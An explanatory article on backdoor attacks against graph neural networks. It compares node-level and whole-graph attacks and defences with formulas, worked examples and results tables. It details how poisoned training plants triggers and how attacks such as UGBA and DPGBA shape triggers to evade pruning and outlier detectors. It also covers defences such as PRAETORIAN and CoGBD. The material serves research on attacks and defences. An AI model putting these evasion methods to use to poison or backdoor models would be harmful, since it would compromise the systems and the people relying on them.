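# Node-level and graph-level backdoor attacks on graph neural networks: why whole-graph representations are harder to manipulate stealthily

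## Graph neural networks, backdoors and the measures of stealth

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that predicts labels from a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model during training. The model then gives a label chosen by the attacker to any input that contains the attacker's chosen pattern, called the trigger, and handles all other inputs normally. The attacker may target the label of one node in a large network or the label of a whole graph. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Stealthy Yet Effective* that whole graphs are harder to attack. They argue that an attack on a node exploits the local way in which these models pass information between neighbours, whereas an attack on a graph has to shift the representation of the entire graph without making the graph look odd.

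The claim matters in practice because whole graphs and single nodes are targets in different applications. Molecules and computer programs usually arrive as whole graphs. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) tested their attack on molecular graphs of active and inactive compounds and on the call graphs of malicious and harmless software, which record which functions call which. In transaction and social networks, the label more often belongs to a node, such as a payment that is licit or illicit. If Wang and colleagues are right, someone who screens software by its call graph can hope to catch poisoned examples by looking for unusual graphs, but a bank that monitors a transaction network has less reason for that hope. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a paper on defending against node-level attacks, supports the node-level part of this argument by noting that a trigger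 attached to a few nodes can preserve the overall topology of a social network and leave the data distribution largely benign. Most research has focused on node-level attacks, as *BadImplant* (2026) notes, so there is less evidence about whole graphs.

### Message passing and readout

Write a graph as $G=(V,E)$, with a set $V$ of $N$ nodes and a set $E$ of edges. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$. In a molecule the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds and the features record the type of atom. The model starts from $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$ and updates every node's vector layer by layer. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, give the general form of layer $k$:

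$$h_v^{(k)}=\text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. AGGREGATE merges the neighbours' vectors into one, for instance by taking their mean, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector, normally through learned weights. This update is called message passing. Suppose a node holds the single number 1 and its two neighbours hold 3 and 5. The neighbours' mean is 4, and if COMBINE takes an average, the node's new value is 2.5. In the next layer, the neighbours' numbers already include information from their own neighbours, so information travels one edge further. After $K$ layers, message passing has carried information to a node only from its K-hop neighbourhood, the nodes within $K$ edges of it.

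For node classification, a final classifier reads $h_v^{(K)}$ and predicts the label of $v$. Graph classification needs one more step, the readout (or pooling), which turns all the node vectors into one vector for the graph:

$$h_G=\text{READOUT}(\{h_v^{(K)}:v\in V\})$$

Common readouts are the mean, the sum and the maximum. A mean readout weights every node equally, so in a molecule of 16 atoms each atom's final vector contributes one sixteenth of $h_G$.

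The training data also differ. Node classification usually uses one large graph in which only some nodes have known labels, while graph classification usually uses many separate graphs, each with a label. Among the datasets used by Xi and colleagues, the Bitcoin network is a single graph of 5,664 transactions, while AIDS, a molecular dataset common in this literature, has 2,000 graphs with an average of about 16 atoms. Graph classification can also involve large graphs, such as the Android call graphs in the same study, which average more than 5,700 nodes.

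Whoever builds the model has some choice between the two tasks, so a fraud detector can face either kind of attack. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) also worked on Bitcoin fraud, but they divided the data into 658 small graphs, and the model classified each one as a whole. Each graph contained one transaction and those that had exchanged money with it, about 12 nodes on average.

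### Planting and activating a backdoor

The usual attack begins with poisoned training. In the notation of Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, the attacker picks a fraction $\gamma$ of the training set $\mathcal D$, inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into each chosen example and replaces its label with the target label $y_t$:

$$\mathcal D_t=\{(x_i+\Delta,\ y_t)\},\qquad |\mathcal D_t|=\gamma\,|\mathcal D|$$

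The victim then trains the model $f$ on the mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Because the poisoned examples share the trigger and the target label $y_t$, the model learns to associate the two. After deployment, the attacker inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into a new input $x$, and the model returns $f(x+\Delta)=y_t$. It still returns the correct label for ordinary inputs.

The plus sign covers several kinds of change, since a trigger can be a small subgraph, an extra node or a pattern in the features. Zhang and colleagues, for example, picked $t$ nodes of a graph at random and replaced the connections among them with those of a random $t$-node subgraph. Relabelling is optional. Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels of the altered examples, while clean-label poisoning alters only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their true labels in place.

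In an evasion attack, as Dai and colleagues define it, the attacker perturbs the input at test time, after training has ended, and cannot change the model's parameters. The attack has to exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attack creates one. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each stage of their backdoor attack contributes by inserting the trigger into training graphs only, test graphs only, or both. The figures below give the share of test graphs that received the target label, counting only graphs whose true label is different.

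| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On Twitter, where the task is to recognise fake accounts from the graph of their contacts, the attack clearly needs both stages. This is less clear on COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks, because a clean model already gives the target label to 52% of the graphs that carry the trigger, and the backdoor adds only 23 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewiring the graphs makes the classifier less accurate, and that on COLLAB its errors lean towards the target class, which has the most training graphs. A high success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a clean model's rate on the same inputs.

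### Poisoned data and tampered models

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can influence the model only by adding examples to the training data. Wang and colleagues add further restrictions. Their attacker does not know the target model's architecture or training settings, can poison only a small fraction of the data, and cannot change labels. Such an attacker often trains a surrogate model to stand in for the unknown target and designs a trigger that works on the surrogate, hoping it will also work on the target.

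Xi and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a pre-trained graph neural network with altered parameters and an unchanged architecture. The victim downloads it, adds a classifier and fine-tunes the combined model on their own task. The attacker does not know that classifier, so the attack targets the representations used as its input. The attacker trains the network to represent graphs that contain the trigger with vectors close to those of the target class, and to give clean graphs nearly the same vectors as the original network did. This requires some data from the victim's task, often as little as 1% of it.

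Results under these two threat models are not comparable. The supplier sets the parameters directly, while the poisoner must rely on the victim's training to install the rule. A defender against poisoning can also inspect the training set, which contains altered graphs and perhaps false labels. When the supplier has tampered with the model, the victim's training data is clean, and the trigger appears only when the attacker uses it.

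The same method can be tested under both threat models. Xi and colleagues reported a success rate of 98.0% on the AIDS molecules when the attacker had access to 1% of the downstream data. Wang and colleagues reran the method with 5% of the training data poisoned and reported 93.21% on the same molecules and the same type of network. The attacker's powers and the division of the data both differed between the two experiments, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong.

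### Success rate, lost accuracy and detection

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs to which the backdoored model assigns the attacker's target label. If the attacker inserts the trigger into 200 test graphs and the model assigns the target label to 164 of them, the ASR is 82%.

The result depends on which inputs are counted among the 200. Zhang and colleagues leave out graphs whose true label is already the target, since a working model would give those the target label even without a trigger. For node classification, Xi and colleagues count all unlabelled nodes within $K$ hops of the trigger, which is a more demanding test than checking only whether the trigger flips the node it is attached to.

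The clean accuracy drop (CAD) is how much less accurate a backdoored model is than a clean model on normal inputs. If the clean model is right on 430 of 500 clean graphs (86%) and the backdoored model on 420 (84%), the CAD is 2 percentage points. The CAD can be slightly negative. In one test on the AIDS dataset, Wang and colleagues found the backdoored model 0.40 percentage points more accurate, a difference small enough to be chance.

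Both measures concern the model's predictions. Detection AUC concerns the inputs. A detector gives each graph $x$ an anomaly score $s(x)$, and the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random poisoned graph $x^+$ scores higher than a random clean graph $x^-$:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

If two poisoned graphs score 3.1 and 2.2, and three clean ones score 1.8, 2.0 and 2.6, there are six possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean graph. The poisoned graph scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. At 100% the detector separates the two groups perfectly, and at 50% it does no better than chance. Below 50% it usually ranks the clean graph as more suspicious. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking, so the attacker's ideal is 50% rather than zero, which is also the goal Wang and colleagues set.

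An AUC measures how well one detector identifies one attack, so another detector might do better when the AUC is low. Even with a high AUC, removing the flagged graphs can discard a lot of clean data. For example, if 50 of 1,000 training graphs are poisoned, a detector might flag 80% of the poisoned graphs and 10% of the clean ones at some threshold. It would then flag 40 poisoned graphs and 95 clean ones, so most of the graphs the defender removed would be clean.

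### What authors mean by stealth

Papers on graph backdoors use the word "stealthy" for at least four properties:

- The backdoored model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues define stealth this way, on the grounds that a defender with a clean validation set could notice a large drop and decline to deploy the model. CAD measures it.
- The attacker poisons few examples. The measure is the poisoning rate $\gamma$, which is 5% by default in the experiments of both Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.
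- The trigger looks normal. Some authors compare simple statistics of graphs with and without the trigger, and others report detection AUC.
- The label fits the content. Clean-label attacks have this property by construction.

An attack can have one of these properties without the others. Yang and colleagues describe an attack on nodes that alters only the labels in the training graph, not its features or edges. That graph contains no inserted pattern to find, but some of its labels are false. A clean-label attack inserts a pattern and leaves the labels correct.

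Papers also combine the properties differently. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), a study of attacks on large pre-trained graph models, requires normal behaviour on clean graphs and a trigger that is inconspicuous and resists detection. But it tests the trigger by removing certain edges from the graph and measuring how often the attack still succeeds. This shows whether the trigger survives cleaning, which a conspicuous trigger might also do.

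Even a normal-looking trigger can be stealthy by one measure and easy to detect by another. Xi and colleagues called their attack evasive partly because it barely changed the graphs' statistics. On the AIDS dataset, the average number of edges per node differed by only 0.0076. Wang and colleagues ran the same method on that dataset, scored the graphs with SIGNET, an anomaly detector trained on clean graphs, and got an AUC of 99.34%. The two set-ups differ, as described above, but it seems that averages over a graph can miss most of what a trained detector picks up.

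### Steering and hiding

Wang and colleagues' claim combines two questions. The first is whether the representation of a whole graph is harder to *steer*, so that a trigger of a given size changes the label less often than it would for a node. ASR is relevant to this question. The second is whether the steering is harder to *hide*, so that an attack with a given success rate is easier to detect. Detection AUC is relevant here.

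A backdoor attack can steer a model's predictions easily and still be easy to detect. On FRANKENSTEIN, a dataset of 4,337 chemical compounds, Wang and colleagues found that the method of Xi and colleagues reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.35% with a detection AUC of 100%. The original results of Xi and colleagues do not suggest that whole graphs resist steering either. Their attack succeeded at least 91.4% of the time on graph classification, against 89.7% and 69.1% on two node-classification networks, although success was counted more strictly for nodes, so the comparison is loose. The theorems Wang and colleagues offer for their claim concern only hiding, not how easily a trigger can change a graph's label.

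## How a trigger reaches a single node

Wang and colleagues contrast whole-graph attacks with node-level attacks, in which message passing carries a trigger's influence directly to its target. The strength of that influence can be calculated, and it is large for a node with few neighbours and small for a node with many. The first node-level attacks did badly at making the trigger look normal, which is a separate problem.

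### Why distant nodes are unaffected

In a $K$-layer network, the prediction for a node $v$ depends only on its $K$-hop neighbourhood, so once the weights are fixed, a change further away cannot alter that prediction. Poisoned nodes outside the neighbourhood can affect it only during training, by influencing the weights that the model applies to every node.

Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, express the effect of a trigger as a sum. They use a simplified network that combines features over $l$ layers without learned weights in between. Let $\pi_{vu}$ be the weight that node $u$'s features have in the final vector of $v$, let $\pi'_{vu}$ be that weight after the attack, and let $\Delta x_u$ be any change the attacker makes to $u$'s features. The vector of $v$ then shifts by

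$$\Delta h_v=\sum_u(\pi'_{vu}-\pi_{vu})\,x_u+\sum_u\pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u$$

The first sum covers changes to the connections and the second covers changes to the features. A weight is zero if no path of at most $l$ edges joins $u$ to $v$, so distant nodes add nothing to either sum. If the model has two layers that take plain averages, a single trigger node attached to $v$ changes the vectors of $v$ and its immediate neighbours, but not those of nodes further away.

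The shift also has to point in the right direction. Pan and Chen show that a small shift makes the target label more likely only if

$$\langle w_{y_t}-\bar w_v,\ \Delta h_v\rangle>0$$

Here $w_{y_t}$ is the classifier's weight vector for the target class, and $\bar w_v$ is the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by the model's current class probabilities for $v$. Poisoned training helps the attacker meet this condition by adjusting the weights until the trigger's shift counts as evidence for the target class.

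### Few neighbours and many neighbours

Suppose that $v$ has three neighbours, and that all four nodes have the feature 0. The attacker attaches a trigger node with the feature 1. If each layer averages a node's own value with those of its neighbours, $v$ now averages five numbers:

$$\frac{0+0+0+0+1}{5}=\frac15$$

Without the trigger, the result would be 0. If $v$ had 50 neighbours instead of three, the result would be 1/52, or about 0.019, less than a tenth as much. The attacker could restore the original effect by raising the trigger's feature from 1 to 10.4, but that value would be conspicuous in a graph where every other node's feature is 0.

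The drop is less steep in a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common designs. A GCN multiplies a neighbour's features by $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The trigger node's only neighbour is $v$, so its $d$ is 2. Its weight is $1/\sqrt{5\times2}\approx0.32$ when $v$ has three other neighbours and $1/\sqrt{52\times2}\approx0.10$ when $v$ has 50. The trigger counts for more than it would in a plain average because it has no other connections.

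Researchers test these attacks on graphs in which many nodes have few neighbours. In Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, each paper has four neighbours on average. In OGB-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers and about 1.17 million links, the average is about 14. Locality therefore makes a typical paper easy to influence and a heavily cited one harder.

Adding trigger nodes increases the trigger's effect on $v$ even if only one of them is linked to $v$. In the example with three neighbours, a single trigger node gives $v$ a value of 0.14 after two layers of averaging. With three interconnected trigger nodes that have the feature 1, one of them linked to $v$, the value is 0.19. The two extra nodes strengthen the signal that the linked node passes to $v$ in the second layer.

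### Early triggers were easy to prune

In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested existing node-level attacks on OGB-arxiv. The strongest was Xi and colleagues' GTA, which generates a separate trigger for each node. With three-node triggers on 80 training nodes, GTA had a success rate of 37.4%. The rate rose to 94.8% with 2,400 poisoned nodes, but an attack that adds so many triggers and false labels is more likely to be discovered.

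The triggers also broke a regularity of the graph. Many real networks show homophily, which means that connected nodes tend to have similar features. Papers mostly cite papers on related subjects, for example. Dai and colleagues measured the similarity of two feature vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Removing the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, while accuracy on clean nodes fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%. Discarding the labels of the nodes at the ends of those edges as well lowered the success rate to 0.04%.

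Pruning was less effective against a simpler attack, which drew its trigger features at random from a distribution fitted to the real nodes. It cut that attack's success rate from 70.8% to 31.2%. GTA's generator optimises only for attack success, with no constraint to keep its triggers close to the real data. These results weaken any simple version of Wang and colleagues' contrast, because a node-level trigger leaves most of the graph unchanged but a defender who checks individual edges can still find it.

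### UGBA: triggers that resemble their neighbours

Dai and colleagues responded with an attack of their own, UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack). It requires every edge inside the trigger, and the edge that joins the trigger to its target, to connect similar nodes:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E_B}\text{sim}(u,v)\ge T$$

$\mathcal E_B$ is the set of these edges. The threshold $T$ was 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.5 on the other three datasets, because linked papers in OGB-arxiv are already more alike. In training, the requirement becomes a penalty of $\max(0,\ T-\text{sim}(u,v))$ for each edge. When $T = 0.8$, the penalty is 0.15 for an edge with a similarity of 0.65 and zero for any edge above the threshold.

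A small neural network generates the trigger's features and internal edges from the target node's features. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph and adjusting the generator so that its triggers make the surrogate misclassify nodes while keeping the similarity penalty low. The attacker trains the generator on nodes throughout the training graph so that its triggers will also work on nodes that appear later.

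UGBA saves on poisoned nodes by choosing them carefully. The attacker trains another GCN to represent the nodes and groups those outside the target class into clusters. A node near the centre of a cluster is representative, so a trigger that works on it should work on similar nodes. But if the node has many neighbours, its false label can spoil their predictions too and lower the model's accuracy. UGBA therefore scores a node by its distance from the cluster centre plus a penalty for its number of neighbours:

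$$m(v)=\lVert h_v-h_c\rVert_2+\lambda\,\deg(v)$$

The paper's text selects the nodes with the highest scores. Its stated aim calls for the lowest, so the wording is probably a slip.

On OGB-arxiv, UGBA used only 160 poisoned nodes with three-node triggers. Its success rate, averaged over three types of graph neural network, was 96.6% without a defence and 93.1% after pruning. GTA's rates were 75.0% and 0.01%, respectively. Clean accuracy was 64.1% for the undefended UGBA model and 65.5% for a model trained on the clean graph. The false labels made up about 1% of the labels available for training.

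Even a single trigger node worked fairly well. Dai and colleagues varied the trigger's size on OGB-arxiv and found the following success rates.

| Trigger nodes | No defence | Pruning | Pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

The jump from one trigger node to two fits the calculation above, in which extra nodes strengthen the signal reaching the target. With two nodes, there was already little room for improvement.

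Attaching nodes at test time is less effective if the attacker has not poisoned the training data. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with two evasion attacks that inject nodes into the graph after training. Against a GCN with pruning on OGB-arxiv, the evasion attacks succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 94% for UGBA. The attacks also differ in how their nodes are designed, so the gap may not be due to poisoning alone. Still, the 66% success rate suggests that an attacker can often change a node's prediction by altering its neighbourhood, even without a backdoor.

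### DPGBA: triggers that resemble typical nodes

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of exactly 1, although one is ten times as long. UGBA's generator can therefore satisfy its similarity constraint and still produce very large features, which help a trigger outweigh the target's real neighbours.

Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's triggers had unusually large features and lay far from the real nodes. They tested whether a defender could easily exploit this using DOMINANT, an outlier detector that compresses and reconstructs a graph's features and connections. Because the detector learns mostly from ordinary nodes, it reconstructs unusual ones poorly. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 medical papers, discarding the 3% of nodes with the largest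 reconstruction errors cut UGBA's success rate from 92.3% to 0%. The success rate of GTA, another attack, fell from 86.6% to 0%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

The same test barely affected attacks with random triggers, but these succeeded only about 30% of the time to begin with. Zhang and Dai explain this as a shortcut in learning, where a model associates an extreme pattern with the target label more easily than an ordinary one. A generator that optimises for success therefore tends to produce outliers.

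Their attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), sets the trigger generator against a second network that learns to tell trigger nodes from real ones. Let $f_d$ be the second network's estimate of the probability that a node is real. The two networks train on opposite goals:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\ \sum_{v\in\mathcal V_s}\log f_d(v)+\sum_{g\in\mathcal T}\log\big(1-f_d(g)\big)$$

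Here $\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the generator and the detector, $\mathcal T$ is the set of triggers and $\mathcal V_s$ is a set of typical real nodes. DPGBA excludes unusual real nodes from $\mathcal V_s$ because the generator could otherwise evade the detector by copying them.

Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn, so DPGBA compensates in three ways. It rewards the generator when nodes with triggers have similar vectors, which gives the model a consistent pattern to memorise. It also rewards the generator for moving those vectors towards the target class and away from the others. Finally, it gives more weight to nodes that are difficult to attack. If the surrogate already assigns a node to the target class with probability $p$, the node's weight is $e^{-p}$, so a node with $p = 0.1$ counts a little more than twice as much as one with $p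 = 0.9$.

With outlier detection in place, DPGBA succeeded 93.9% of the time on Cora, 91.8% on PubMed, 94.8% on Flickr (a network of 89,250 images) and about 92.4% on OGB-arxiv. On OGB-arxiv, the detector could flag 3% of the training graph, or more than 4,000 nodes, and the attacker had added only about 1,700 trigger nodes. The test somewhat favoured the attack, because DPGBA had used the same detector, DOMINANT, to choose its typical nodes. Zhang and Dai also tried five other detectors, and the success rate never fell below 90%.

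A trigger node can resemble the average node in a graph and still differ noticeably from its neighbours. Pan and Chen measured this on OGB-arxiv using the average cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours.

| Attack | Clean nodes | Poisoned target nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

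UGBA's triggers are almost as similar to their neighbours as clean nodes are, but DPGBA's are not, which makes DPGBA vulnerable to the edge pruning that UGBA was built to survive. When Zhang and Dai tested DPGBA against pruning, they added UGBA's similarity penalty, and the combined attack succeeded between 88.6% and 94.7% of the time. An attacker who wants to evade both pruning and outlier detection has to optimise for both.

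### What newer defences look for

Two defences from May 2026 look for properties that all effective triggers are assumed to share. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents the first, PRAETORIAN, which is based on the fact that a trigger must contribute enough to a node's vector to outweigh the genuine evidence. To do this, an attacker can use a few trigger nodes with strong influence or spread the influence over more nodes, which then tend to have closely related features.

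PRAETORIAN scores nodes for both signs. It measures a node's influence by hiding the node's features and recording how much the predictions for its neighbours change. It measures how closely a node is related to those around it by hiding the features and reconstructing them from the surrounding nodes. It treats an unusually small reconstruction error as suspicious, whereas DOMINANT flags large ones. The two scores catch different attacks. On OGB-arxiv, the reconstruction score alone cut DPGBA's success rate to almost zero but left GTA's at 96.0%. The influence score alone cut GTA's to almost zero but left DPGBA's at 92.7%.

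Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN lowered the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. Average clean accuracy was 0.62 percentage points lower than for models trained on clean graphs. The defence identified about 95% of the poisoned target nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, but deleting them and retraining normally still left an average success rate of 66.1%. The larger reduction came from also training the model not to give the suspicious nodes their target label.

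*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* also reports attacks designed to evade this defence. One used a single trigger node, which has no other trigger nodes to be correlated with, and poisoned only nodes already in the target class. Its success rate was at most 18.1%. Another added noise to the trigger features. Its success rate could exceed 80%, but only with so many poisoned nodes or such large triggers that clean accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points.

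Pan and Chen base their defence, CoGBD, on the mismatch between a node and its neighbours. CoGBD learns to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, and flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It then cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the model away from the labels of suspected targets. With this defence in place, the UGBA, GTA and DPGBA attacks succeeded at most 2.9% of the time on each of four datasets. On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD found only 69% of DPGBA's trigger nodes, but it also found 86% of the poisoned targets, which was enough to cut the success rate to 0.06%.

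CoGBD also defends against SPEAR, an attack that adds no nodes or edges but changes some of a node's own features, five of 128 on OGB-arxiv. RIGBD, an earlier defence, removes edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply. SPEAR has no trigger edges to remove, so it still succeeded 96.6% of the time against RIGBD on OGB-arxiv. CoGBD reduced that rate to zero. The poisoned nodes there had an average similarity to their neighbours of only 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes, which suggests that SPEAR changed the five features by a large amount. On Flickr the averages were almost the same, 0.31 for poisoned nodes and 0.32 for clean ones, yet CoGBD still stopped the attack, so its detector must pick up more than this average. The main tests cover only attacks that existed before CoGBD, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had prepared for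 it.

The two studies disagree sharply about older defences. Both report the success rate of DPGBA on OGB-arxiv with 565 poisoned nodes.

| Defence | *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | Pan and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 96.8% |
| Edge pruning | 90.9% | 0.2% |
| Outlier detection | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| RIGBD | 61.5% | 0.02% |
| The study's own defence | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Part of the disagreement may come from when the defender intervenes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* applies pruning and outlier detection only to the training graph, although a defender could also use them on new inputs. Zhang and Dai's outlier test filtered the test nodes and their triggers, and it reduced GTA's success rate on PubMed to 0%. With filtering only during training, the rate on the same dataset was 94.9%. The version of DPGBA could also matter, since adding the similarity penalty makes it resistant to pruning.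 Neither explanation accounts for the difference in RIGBD's results, so it is uncertain how well RIGBD defends against DPGBA.

Retraining may also protect a model. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep learning new tasks and found that eight existing graph backdoors faded over a sequence of 35 tasks. They then designed a trigger whose effect on the model's weights is compatible with what the model learned from clean data, so methods that stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks can also preserve the backdoor. They claim that the attack persists through later updates and withstands representative defences. But their attacker controls the whole training process during the first task, which is far more power than the poisoning attacks above assume.

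## How a trigger moves the representation of a whole graph

A trigger's effect on a single node's representation is diluted only by that node's K-hop neighbourhood, while its effect on a whole graph's representation is diluted by every other node in the graph. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks on graph classification therefore often need larger triggers or triggers with a rare structure. The arithmetic of pooling partly supports this argument, but it assumes the model's weights are fixed, and a backdoor attack works by changing them.

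### How the readout dilutes a trigger

Suppose the attacker replaces $M$ of a graph's $N$ nodes with trigger nodes. Let $\mu$ be the average vector of the normal nodes and $\mu_t$ the average vector of the trigger nodes. With a mean readout, the graph's vector changes from $\mu$ to

$$h_G'=\Big(1-\frac MN\Big)\mu+\frac MN\,\mu_t$$

so the shift is

$$h_G'-h_G=\frac MN\,(\mu_t-\mu)$$

Wang and colleagues use this formula in the theoretical argument for their claim. It is exact if the replaced nodes had average vectors and the remaining nodes keep theirs. The fraction $M/N$ is the trigger share.

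If four trigger nodes have the value 1 and all other nodes have the value 0, the common readouts give the results below. Without the trigger, every readout would give 0.

| Readout | 40 nodes | 600 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.0067 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 15 times smaller in the larger graph, while the sum and the maximum stay the same. In real graphs, however, the values of the normal nodes also vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the sum varies by about $\sigma\sqrt N$ from graph to graph and the mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Relative to this variation, the trigger's shift is $M/(\sigma\sqrt N)$ for both the sum and the mean. With $\sigma=1$, that is 0.63 for 40 nodes and 0.16 for 600, so the trigger is about four times harder to pick out in the larger graph, rather than 15 times. The trigger cannot raise the maximum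 if a normal node already has a value of 1 or more.

Some models learn how much each node should count. Attention-based pooling gives node $v$ a weight $a_v$, with all the weights adding up to 1:

$$h_G=\sum_{v\in V}a_v\,h_v^{(K)}$$

If the model gives each trigger node ten times the weight of a normal node, the result for the 600-node graph rises from 0.0067 to 40/636, or about 0.063. Hierarchical pooling shrinks the graph in stages by merging groups of nodes or keeping only the nodes with the highest scores. If a model halves the 600-node graph twice and keeps all four trigger nodes, they make up 4 of the 150 remaining nodes, or 2.7%. If the model discards them, only the information they have already passed to their neighbours remains. SAGPool, a widely used design, scores nodes with an attention mechanism and keeps those with the highest scores.

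Dilution depends more on the size of the graph than on the task. Four trigger nodes make up a quarter of an average AIDS molecule. An average paper in the Cora citation network has four neighbours, so a trigger node attached to it supplies one sixth of that paper's average in a plain averaging layer. By this measure, a small molecule is no harder to influence than a typical node, although a program with hundreds of functions may be.

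### Message passing spreads the trigger

Because message passing spreads the trigger's influence before the readout, more than $M$ nodes can contribute to the shift. If $\mathcal N_K(g_t)$ is the set of trigger nodes and all nodes within $K$ edges of them, the mean readout moves by

$$\Delta h_G=\frac1N\sum_{v\in\mathcal N_K(g_t)}\Delta h_v$$

Reaching more nodes does not always shift the graph's representation further. For example, suppose four adjacent nodes in a ring of 40 have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. If each layer averages a node with its two neighbours, six nodes have a value above 0 after one layer and eight after two. But the values still add up to 4, so the mean stays at 0.1.

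A trigger's position matters more when some nodes have many neighbours and others have few. Consider a star of ten nodes, with one hub and nine outer nodes that connect only to the hub. If the hub is a trigger node with the value 1, one layer of averaging gives each outer node 0.5 and leaves the hub with 0.1, so the graph's mean is 0.46. If an outer node is the trigger instead, the mean is 0.06.

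Networks that add the vectors of neighbouring nodes, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN), can increase the total as well as spread it. In the ring, adding would triple the total at each layer. Normal signals would also triple, however, so the trigger would gain an advantage only if the learned weights affected it differently.

### Training can offset the dilution

The weights can do exactly that, which is the main objection to the dilution argument. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries in the graph's vector for each label, and the current label leads the target label by a score of $b$. Let $w$ be the target label's weights minus the current label's. The trigger changes the prediction if

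$$\frac MN\,w\cdot(\mu_t-\mu)>b$$

In the example with four trigger nodes and $b=2$, the weight on the trigger's feature must exceed 20 for a graph of 40 nodes and 300 for a graph of 600. If normal nodes always have the value 0 for this feature, even a weight of 300 leaves the predictions for clean graphs unchanged. The network can also split this weight across layers, for instance by multiplying the trigger's value by 10 before the readout and by 30 after it.

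This amplification has limits. Training usually starts from small weights and often penalises large ones, so the model may not learn a weight of 300 from a few poisoned graphs. If normal nodes sometimes have the trigger's feature, a large weight will also distort predictions for clean graphs. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a model amplifies a trigger.

### The random-subgraph attack

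The attack of Zhang and colleagues, which rewires randomly chosen nodes to match a random subgraph, provides some of this evidence. The attacker sets the number of trigger nodes $t$ and the trigger's density $\rho$, which is the share of node pairs with an edge between them. For a trigger with $e$ edges,

$$\rho=\frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

The attacker creates the trigger by connecting each pair of its $t$ nodes with probability $\rho$. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $t$ to 20% of the average number of nodes per graph and $\rho$ to 0.8. In the Twitter dataset, where graphs average 63 nodes, the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 edges.

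The trigger covers a large share of the graph's nodes, 20%, but the attack changes only the connections among those 13 nodes. They form 78 of the graph's roughly 1,950 node pairs. If the trigger's random pattern is unrelated to the existing connections, about 38 pairs change, or 2% of the total. Yet the backdoored model gave the target label to 82% of these graphs, compared with 24% for a clean model, so most of the effect comes from training.

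Success rates rose with the trigger's size, its density and the poisoning rate. On Twitter, increasing the trigger share to 30% raised the success rate to 90% and lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points. The pooling formula predicts that larger triggers will do better. In that formula, poisoning more graphs leaves the size of the change in each graph the same, so the benefit must come from the model learning the trigger better.

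The trigger also has to be distinctive. Zhang and colleagues removed edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density from 0.1 to 0.5, and used a trigger with a density of 0.3. The success rate tended to fall as the graphs became denser, and dipped further where their density matched the trigger's. Triggers built to imitate the structure of natural networks were less effective than random ones.

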